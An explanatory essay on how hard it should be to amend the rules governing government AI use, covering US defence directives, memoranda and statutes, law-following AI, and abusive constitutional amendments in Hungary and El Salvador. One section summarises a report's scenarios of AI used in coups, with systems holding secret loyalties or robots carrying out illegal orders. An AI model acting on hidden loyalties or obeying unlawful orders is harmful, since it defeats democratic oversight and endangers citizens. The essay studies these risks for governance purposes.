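# How hard it should be to change the rules that government AI follows

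## What rules government AI follows and who can change them

Rules govern how governments use AI systems in their armed forces, intelligence services, police forces and offices. Some are very general, such as a constitutional guarantee of privacy, and others are narrow, such as a clause in a software contract. A government's rulebook is all the binding rules on what its AI systems may do, from the constitution down to the written instructions that steer a model. Somebody has the power to change each rule, and constitutional lawyers have long argued about how hard such changes should be. With AI, the question has become practical. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly played a part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped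 with targeting in the fighting with Iran.

### The layers of a rulebook

The US rules on autonomous weapons show how the layers work together. The central text is a U.S. Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, picks and attacks targets by itself. Designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a listed exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into use.

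Presidential orders, statutes, treaties and the Constitution rank above the directive. The contracts with the companies that supply the AI rank below it, followed by the texts that shape the model's behaviour directly. These texts include the model specification, in which a developer describes how a model should behave, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs the model places ahead of every request.

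| Layer | Who can change it | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | In the US, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states; elsewhere often a legislative supermajority, sometimes with a referendum | Usually years; months where one party already holds the votes |
| Treaty | The parties together, for the text; one government alone, for its own membership, where the treaty allows withdrawal | Years to amend; often months of notice to leave |
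| Statute | The legislature, with the executive's signature or over its veto | Months to years; the US defence authorisation bill gives one opening a year |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, within the powers a statute gives it | Months to years where the law requires public consultation |
| Presidential memorandum | The president alone | A day for the text; a few months for the orders that follow from it |
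| Department directive | The head of the department or a deputy | Weeks to months |
| Contract | Government and vendor together; the government alone can usually end it | Weeks, or at the next renewal |
| Model specification or system prompt | The developer, or whoever operates the system | Hours for a prompt; weeks or more if the model needs retraining |

The speeds are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they assume that the people in the middle column want the change. Directive 3000.09 shows how much depends on that assumption. The department first issued it in November 2012 and did not replace it until January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, and a review every year from then on, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The procedure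 for changing the directive had stayed the same, but the people in charge wanted something different.

The memorandum itself is one layer higher and hardly more stable, since the president who signed it can withdraw it at any time. It rescinds its predecessor in a single line, one of several US reversals in 2025 and 2026. It also forbids using AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance, but under a closing clause it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

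Higher layers of law override lower ones, but a constitutional right restrains an AI system only if someone has built it into the model's training, its prompt or the permissions around it. The person who does this can also leave the right out.

### Amendment rules, entrenchment and lock-in

An amendment rule specifies who may change another rule and by what procedure. The middle column of the table briefly lists amendment rules. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of the same kind. For example, a legislature entrenches a statute if it requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it when other statutes need only a simple majority.

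Moving a rule up a layer has much the same effect. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do this for parts of the weapons directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into statute, set criteria for testing, and rule out AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. If the bill became law, a deputy secretary could no longer drop the review alone.

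Some requirements that seem to entrench a rule do very little to make it harder to change. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress already requires the Secretary of Defense to report any change to the directive on autonomous weapons to the defence committees within 30 days, with reasons. This informs the committees and perhaps gives them an occasion for a hearing, but it doesn't let them veto the change. Forethought is therefore right to complain in its policy post that the department could rescind the directive at any point. Its claim that only the directive governs autonomous weapons goes a little far, since the law of war binds the people who use these weapons whatever the directive contains.

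Even a statute restrains an executive only if the executive obeys it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has responded to recent defence statutes by denying that Congress may limit its power, or by refusing outright to follow them. Congress then has to rely on hearings, impeachment and its control of funding. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change lawfully, but it doesn't restrain a leader who is ready to break the law.

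Making rules hard to change risks lock-in, where a rule stays in force after it has become mistaken because nobody can change it in time. For example, a flat rule that a human must select every target would leave a ship's crew helpless against a salvo of missiles that arrives faster than anyone can select targets. The U.S. Department of Defense foresaw this case and exempted from senior review supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and bases against such attacks, provided they engage equipment and not people. If the department had missed the case, it could have corrected its directive within weeks, whereas correcting a constitutional clause might have taken years.

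### Changing a rule, reinterpreting it, waiving it

A government can escape a rule without touching its text, so it helps to keep three acts apart.

Changing a rule means altering or repealing its wording under the amendment rule. The change leaves a trace, at least where the rule is public.

Reinterpreting a rule changes what it allows without changing its words. The key phrase of the weapons directive is easy to reinterpret. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and says that no single fixed level of human judgment suits every context. This flexibility has legitimate uses, since a minefield-clearing robot and a cruise missile raise different problems, but it also means that practice can change a great deal while the directive's wording stays the same.

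NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Either arrangement could count as an appropriate level of human judgment, depending on who interprets the phrase. Definitions also matter because they determine which systems a rule covers, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

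A waiver is an official's permission to depart from a rule whose text stays unchanged. Under the 2023 text of the weapons directive, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver paragraph sets no time limit. A waiver leaves the duty to preserve human judgment formally in place but removes the review meant to verify that the weapon meets it. The White House memorandum sets stricter limits on its own waiver, which lets an agency keep working with a company whose contract it would otherwise have to end. That waiver may last at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Congress has since required that it be notified of any waiver under the weapons directive.

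Officials can use one of these routes in place of another. If a legislature makes the text of the rules very hard to change but doesn't restrict interpretation and waiver, officials under pressure will probably reinterpret or waive the rules instead.

### Why AI raises the stakes

Written rules have never been the only restraint on rulers. Rulers also rely on people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or delay, for example by losing a file or asking for the instruction in writing. In December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought judges in its policy post that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. "Probably" seems about right, since the post gives no supporting detail and nobody can know what would have happened if the officers had been more obedient.

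The general point applies beyond South Korea. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI that could replace those people would end this dependence. The report is concerned with systems well beyond those of 2025, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

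Open loyalty bears most directly on rules. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations. In another, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him proceed.

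### Law-following AI, and the question of which law

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents should be loyal to their principals (the people or bodies they act for) only within the bounds of the law. By AI agents, it means systems that do computer-based work as competently as human experts. It argues that designers should build these agents to refuse illegal actions, and that the law should place duties directly on the agents, about as broad as the duties that bind people. The article calls agents without this constraint "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be far more prone to abuse and tyranny.

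The article also supports holding officials liable for misusing an agent, but regards liability as weak in government, where immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from being held responsible for lawless acts.

Earlier writers on this subject mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code before a machine went into service. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that picture outdated, because these models can read statutes as written. The agent they describe would find the law that applies, reason about it, consult a lawyer in hard cases and keep track of relevant changes. Tracking changes is useful because an agent with frozen rules would go on obeying a statute long after its repeal. The drawback is that an agent that refuses to do something because it is illegal would stop refusing as soon as the law allowed it.

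Suppose a statute bars the government from using AI to search the private messages of opposition legislators. The president orders a search, and the AI agent refuses. The president's party then repeals the statute by an ordinary majority. When the president repeats the order, the agent finds no law against it and carries out the search. Repeal might not have been enough with human staff, because some of them would have balked at an order that was now legal but still outrageous. Because the agent refuses only illegal orders, the legislators were protected only by how hard the statute was to repeal.

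Requiring government AI to follow the law constrains a government less if the government can rewrite that law. O'Keefe and colleagues give core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples of what the AI should follow. Constitutional law helps where the constitution is hard to amend, but an ordinary majority can usually change criminal statutes. Forethought's policy post lists the choice of laws as an open question and mentions a more minimal requirement, that government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order. This would cover some abuses that a compliant legislature had made legal, but somebody would have to judge what counts as undermining, which the post describes as hard.

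None of this makes law-following a bad idea. Plenty of soldiers and officials have carried out unlawful orders, and an agent that reliably refused them would do better than they did. But the proposal makes much more depend on the amendment rule.

The coups report recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and limits on how much military AI any one person can direct, but it acknowledges a "real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations". It argues that no single person could remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight and terms of service that a vendor enforces by technical means. It also says that others will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never plan one.

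Vendor terms are a weaker example now than when the report appeared. Fourteen months later, the White House memorandum directed national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) extends this requirement to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", that lacks prior approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Vendors can still decline to sell, but their terms do little to constrain the government if it can refuse to buy from vendors that insist on them.

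The argument about opportunity seems stronger, because it requires only that removal be slow and visible enough to deter a leader. The report adds that leaders who do not yet know who will control the strongest systems have reason to accept limits that would also bind their rivals. If so, amendment rules are easier to agree on before anyone has the advantage.

### Two opposite errors

An amendment rule for government AI can make change too easy or too hard. If change is too easy, a leader can remove a good rule. This is called an abusive amendment when the leader follows the correct procedure but the change weakens democracy or lifts limits on those in power. If change is too hard, nobody can remove a bad rule, which is called lock-in.

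People who worry mainly about one of these errors sometimes acknowledge the other. Forethought's policy post, which favors new limits, grants that some of them may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. The White House memorandum, which criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, still keeps a directive on autonomous weapons and orders yearly reviews of it. Yearly review is a sensible guard against lock-in, though it also provides a regular opportunity to loosen the limits.

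When laws are hard to pass, gaps in the law also last longer. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft on military AI largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that contained the draft, in protest over the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, and that its members were divided mainly over spending and Iran. Although both parties on the committee had agreed to put the weapons review into statute, for the time being it remained in a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite on its own.

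## How US rules on federal AI were rescinded, replaced and waived

The review of autonomous weapons is one of many federal AI rules that the executive branch can rewrite without Congress. Between January 2025 and the end of 2026, the Trump administration rewrote or withdrew many of the others. It removed some in a day and others after months, but a few duties survived because Congress had written them into statute.

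### From Order 14110 to M-25-21

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Much of it concerned private developers, but it also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. In 2024, OMB issued memoranda M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it.

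President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148 rescinded it in a single list of 78 presidential actions and gave no reason specific to AI.

The two OMB memoranda remained in force after the order was rescinded, because OMB had issued them separately and partly under powers that Congress had given it. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise them, and OMB took 70. The new order also directed agencies to review everything else they had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. An agency that could not do this immediately was in the meantime to grant every exemption the old rules allowed, and so to waive some rules before they were changed.

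On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with M-25-22. The two memoranda on use compare as follows.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that trigger extra duties | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with lists of uses presumed to qualify | A single category, "high-impact" AI, also with a list |
| Outright bans | None, but agencies had to stop a covered use that failed the minimum practices | None, with the same duty to stop |
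| Minimum practices | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, public notice. For rights-impacting AI also checks for discrimination, consultation with affected groups, notice to people harmed by a decision, human appeal, and an opt-out where practicable | Testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeal, feedback from users and the public |
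| Deadline for compliance | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Waivers | By the agency's chief AI officer, in writing, for one application at a time, if compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Nearly the same test, plus an exemption for small, time-limited pilots |
| Public inventory of uses | Yearly, outside defence and intelligence | Yearly, outside defence and intelligence |

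The new memorandum is closer to the old one than the politics would suggest. It kept the basic method, so a risky use still triggers a fixed set of precautions, and an agency that skips them must get a waiver or stop using the AI. It dropped the separate checks for discrimination, the notice to people harmed by a decision and the opt-out, and it gave agencies more time.

### What the statutes saved

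OMB was legally required to replace M-24-10 if it withdrew it. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in 2020, requires OMB to give agencies a memorandum on AI and to update it every two years for a decade. Agencies must then publish plans for following it. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, requires most agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses for five years. It also requires OMB to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and civil liberties.

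These duties survived the change of president, but they mostly require agencies to write things down and publish them. Neither act requires an agency to assess the impact of a risky system, keep a human in charge of it, or let people appeal against its decisions. M-25-21 contains those protections because the new administration chose to keep them, and OMB could remove them in its next update. The same is true of the chief AI officer posts, which began with Order 14110.

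Even where Congress addressed substance, it left OMB a lot of discretion. The 2020 act requires OMB to identify best practices for reducing discriminatory impact or bias, but OMB still dropped the separate discrimination checks. The two statutes protect only what they require, which is little beyond transparency. Transparency is still useful, because outsiders can check an inventory for uses that an agency would rather not discuss.

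### Why an order can fall in a day

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers that a statute grants to the office, and the next president holds the same powers. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, does not bind the president. A president can therefore revoke an order without consulting the public, observing a waiting period or giving reasons. The main legal limit is that revoking an order cannot remove a duty that a statute imposes.

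Regulations take longer to repeal because the act treats repeal as a kind of rule-making. The agency must normally publish its proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones, explain its final decision and wait 30 days before the change takes effect. This often takes more than a year.

Then the agency may have to defend its reasons in court. In *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the regulators had not even considered requiring airbags alone. The Court asked for less in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). It said an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The agency must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. A regulation therefore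 slows a determined administration and opens its reasoning to review, but doesn't stop it.

Turning the rules on government AI into regulations might not make them much harder to change. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment any rule that involves a "military or foreign affairs function", as well as rules on agency management, personnel, contracts, grants and benefits. Most rules on how the government uses AI fall into one of these categories. If the Pentagon reissued its weapons directive as a formal regulation, it could probably still revise the text without seeking public comment. A court could in principle review whether the revision was arbitrary, but courts defer heavily to the military, and someone with the right to sue would have to bring the case.

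Memoranda are even easier to change, since an agency that can issue a document without consultation can usually withdraw it the same way. But in 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end DACA, a programme that began as a departmental memorandum and protected some 700,000 immigrants from deportation, because the Department of Homeland Security had not adequately explained its decision. A similar lawsuit over M-25-21 would be much harder to win, because DACA gave identifiable people something they relied on, whereas the AI memoranda mainly give officials duties.

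An agency has to follow its own regulations until it changes them. The rule comes from *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay, and the regulations left that decision to the board's judgement. He alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to be deported, with his name on it. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to try to prove this. The Attorney General could change the regulation, but could not dictate the board's decision while the regulation stood. Twenty years later the Court applied the same reasoning to President Nixon, whose administration had issued a regulation giving the Watergate special prosecutor independence and had not revoked it.

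Applied to AI, the *Accardi* rule would force a leader to change a limit openly before crossing it. But courts enforce the rule less readily for internal guidance than for published regulations. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that a tax agent had made in violation of his agency's manual. And the people a weapons directive protects, such as foreign civilians near a target, would rarely be able to sue in an American court.

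### The national-security rules

M-24-10 and M-25-21 both exclude national security systems. For those, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, and his administration published an accompanying framework that went further than the civilian rules. According to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

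Some of the prohibitions, such as the one on using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech, mostly repeated existing law. Others went further, barring agencies from using AI to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or, with narrow exceptions, to infer emotional states. Agencies also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

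In a single line of the June 2026 memorandum, the White House rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which includes the framework. Agencies must still follow the prohibitions that only repeated existing law, but those that went beyond it no longer apply.

The memorandum gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a replacement governance policy, and it ordered a classified annex on the same timetable. The new policy should match the civilian rules, M-25-21 in particular, "to the extent appropriate". Ordering this policy partly answers EPIC's complaint that the memorandum contains no framework for protecting rights. But M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so even a policy that copied it exactly would restore the precautions without the prohibitions.

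The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The association interprets the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Under such a policy, legal limits matter more, and so do the department's own limits beyond the law, which the president or the secretary can remove.

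### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue rewrite

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* recounts that Ash Carter issued the original directive on autonomous weapons when he was Deputy Secretary of Defense. The 2023 version changed little. Garamone (2023), writing on an official military website in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment, and reported that the core of the directive stayed the same. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the department had not changed the policy radically, but thought the policy was an inadequate response to the dangers of such weapons.

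People often misremember what the directive requires. Before the 2023 update, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". It constrains them mostly through review by senior officials.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, reviewers must verify before development that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or ask the operator. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check the test results and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the military later makes substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment,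 the weapon must be reviewed again. A rewrite could weaken any of these checks without changing the famous phrase about human judgment.

Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the department until early September to produce a new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Hegseth a list of questions. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how each change might affect American troops. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to harm civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to US forces.

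The department published nothing by the deadline. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reported in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* that the new version was still not public at the end of September. It seems not to have been published by early December either. The department had the extra time Gallego wanted it to have, but nobody outside the department can tell whether it used that time for the analysis he wanted.

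The delay in replacing the weapons directive has done less harm than it might have, because the White House asked for a replacement without repealing the 2023 rules, which remain in force until the new ones are issued. It had repealed NSM-25 before asking for a replacement, so any delay there left a gap.

The contents of the new version are still unknown. Crowell & Moring warns clients that it could radically change how the United States approaches AI in war. Adevărul's report contains one indirect clue. At UN talks in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons, some of them similar to provisions of the 2023 directive. One was a human check on targets that an AI system had identified. This is weak evidence, because governments often reject treaty requirements that they are willing to follow at home.

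The department is meanwhile building a new command to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The planners intend to ask Congress for special authorities, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

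Section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 gives Congress one check on the rewrite by requiring the secretary to report changes to the defence committees within 30 days of making them. The new rules could therefore be in force for a month before the committees hear of them. The notice goes only to the committees, so members of Congress might learn of a new directive that the public has not seen.

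The notice's effect depends on which committee receives it. A friendly committee can file it without acting, but a hostile one can call witnesses and attach conditions to funding. Legal 500 reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

### Waiving even the prohibitions

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, first issued its own AI rules, Directive 139-08, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, DHS quietly issued a revision in 2026 that lets its chief AI officer waive "any requirement" of the directive, including its bans on certain uses.

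The officer must consult other relevant officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. No waiver may override a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. MeriTalk mentions no time limit on waivers and no duty to tell Congress or the public about them.

The DHS directive still bars the department from relying solely on AI output to arrest or search someone, impose a civil penalty or refuse a government benefit. But the chief AI officer can waive a ban for a particular system, and someone reading the directive might not learn of the waiver. M-25-21 is stricter about its own waivers, which apply only to the minimum practices, cover one application at a time, and must be reported to OMB within 30 days.

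The outer limit on the DHS waiver is only as strict as government-wide policy. The directive also covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems, for which the framework under NSM-25 had a list of banned uses until June 2026. One official's waiver can therefore allow more than it could while the list existed, without any change to the directive.

There are decent reasons to allow some waivers. An agency shouldn't have to wait for a full revision to use a translation tool that breaks a badly drafted rule, and DHS has used the revision to clarify that translation and transcription do not count as relying solely on AI. But such a clarification publicly narrows the rule for everyone. A power to waive the ban on AI-only arrests is harder to justify by administrative convenience, and it leaves the decision to an official whose job includes promoting the use of AI.

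### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Other rules are weak from the start. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, on topics such as department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 on how closely the department's projects follow the memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries NPR's coverage, gives the main findings.

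GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of more than 300 military AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

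Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document is a memo, not a department instruction, although the department had signalled that its staff should carry it out. Staffing is also a problem. The division that helps teach the guidelines had authority in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify the oversight office's responsibilities, but had done neither by 22 October.

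The memo lost some of its effect without being repealed, and the same could happen to a stronger rule. The Senate committee's draft statute would rely on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to check autonomous weapons, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The tenets have firmer backing for weapons than for other projects. Czyz told NPR that they grew out of earlier ethical principles, and the 2023 weapons directive requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with those principles. If the rewrite drops that requirement, the principles will become advice again, even though the document that contains them will not have changed.

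### The argument over the changes

The administration's case is mainly about speed. In the June memorandum, the White House argued that earlier rules had slowed adoption and made the military depend on single vendors, while competitors developed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. In its fact sheet, the White House calls NSM-25 outdated, says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", and maintains that civil liberties remain non-negotiable. Commanders and agency heads are to be held accountable for protecting those liberties through the chain of command.

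In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth went further, arguing that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Outside government, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum as a step towards modernising defence and intelligence institutions in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco).

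Critics reply that promising to respect the law is not enough without instructions on how to do it. EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on keeping AI within constitutional rights. It also objects that some of the wording refers only to the rights of American citizens, when those protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Gallego argues that if a rushed rule leads to friendly fire or civilian deaths, the military loses some of the power that the speed was supposed to bring.

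Speed is a much stronger reason to drop procedures than to drop the old framework's prohibitions. Every review takes time, and a review that never stops a bad system only causes delay. But lifting the ban on inferring a person's religion from biometric data, for example, doesn't help an agency deploy logistics software faster. The memorandum and the fact sheet name no system that NSM-25 delayed. Critics have not yet pointed to a harm that resulted from the repeal, though much of what happens in national security systems is secret and few outsiders would know.

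Both sides have also relied on presidential memorandums, which are weak because a president can issue or revoke one with a single signature. Biden put his limits on national security AI in a memorandum a few months before he left office, and his successor removed them the same way. The June 2026 memorandum is just as easy to revoke.

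## How leaders use lawful amendments to remove limits on themselves

A president can't remove a constitutional limit with a signature alone, but a leader who also controls the votes needed to amend the constitution can. In the past three decades, several elected leaders have had those votes and used them to weaken courts or stay in office longer. They mostly followed the prescribed procedure, so anyone who objects has to explain why a lawful change was wrong.

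### What makes an amendment abusive

The practice is usually called "abusive constitutionalism", a name given to it by David Landau, a law professor at Florida State University. *Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2013) describes how leaders in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela amended or replaced their constitutions in ways that made the state significantly less democratic. Landau argued that military coups had fallen out of favour and that reworking the constitution served some of the same ends. Elections continue under the new rules, but the people in office become harder to remove, and they gain influence over the courts and watchdogs that used to check them.

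The definition depends on what an amendment does, not on how it passed, because amendment rules mostly just require enough votes. If two-thirds of a parliament can strengthen a court, the same two-thirds can usually abolish it. The vote measures support only on the day it is held, but the amendment may leave the losing side unable to win later, however popular it becomes.

An amendment can be foolish without being abusive. For example, a constitutional ban on income tax might ruin the public finances, but the public could still vote out the party that passed it.

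Landau and Rosalind Dixon, another constitutional lawyer, later wrote *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (2021), which defines abuse in terms of damage to a minimum core of democracy, made up of competitive elections, the political freedoms they need, and independent bodies that keep incumbents within bounds. In a 2021 reply to commentators on the legal blog Balkinization, they added that leaders can do the same damage through court rulings, ordinary statutes and informal changes in political practice. This matters for AI because most rules on government AI are not in constitutions.

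Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes "legalistic autocrats" who win an election and then use the mandate to legally dismantle the constitutional system they inherited. Because each step is legal, the danger is hard to see early on. Scheppele advises people to become suspicious when a leader persistently attacks the institutions that check him or the rules that hold him to account.

### Hungary after 2010

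In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53% of the party-list vote in Hungary. The country elected many of its members of parliament in single-seat districts, which favoured the largest party, so the alliance got 263 of the 386 seats, five more than the two-thirds needed to amend any part of the constitution. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and amendments did not require a referendum.

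In 1995, Hungary's parliament added a clause to the constitution to stop a government from writing a new one alone. The clause required four-fifths of members to approve the rules for drafting a new constitution. But two-thirds of members could delete the clause, like any other, and the new majority did so in July 2010. This was a two-step amendment, in which a leader first loosens the amendment rule and then uses the looser rule to change what the original rule protected.

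Parliament passed the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, while most of the opposition stayed away. *Continuity with Deficiencies* notes that the president promulgated it a week later, on the first anniversary of the governing parties' election victory.

The majority also took control of the bodies that might have objected. It let the governing parties nominate Constitutional Court judges without the opposition's agreement, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. András Baka, the chief justice of the Supreme Court, had criticised the government's judicial reforms. According to AP (2026), Orbán's government removed him three years before his term ended, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014 that this had violated his rights.

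Then Fidesz made its own policies hard to undo. Von Bogdandy and Spieker (2022) explain in *How to Set Aside Hungarian Cardinal Laws* that its main tool was the cardinal law, a statute that parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. Hungary had similar laws before 2010, but Fidesz extended them to many more subjects. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, counts around 35 areas, including constitutional matters, family policy and taxation. A later government with an ordinary majority could therefore win an election on a promise to change the tax system but lack the votes to do so.

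Long terms of office had a similar effect. Fidesz gave Constitutional Court judges 12 years and the heads of the judiciary nine, so its appointees would stay in office after a lost election. Its appointees on the Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. Gizińska points out that the two powers could have been used together to dissolve a hostile parliament. *Continuity with Deficiencies* had already warned of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacked an amending majority.

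### El Salvador from 2021 to 2025

El Salvador had a better-designed amendment rule. One Legislative Assembly had to approve a change and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds, so an election would normally fall in between. The constitution also banned immediate presidential re-election and declared that nobody could amend the principle of alternation in the presidency.

In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, exactly two-thirds. On its first day the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. That September the replacement judges interpreted the constitution as allowing Bukele a second consecutive term. He won it in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in the assembly, which it had recently made smaller.

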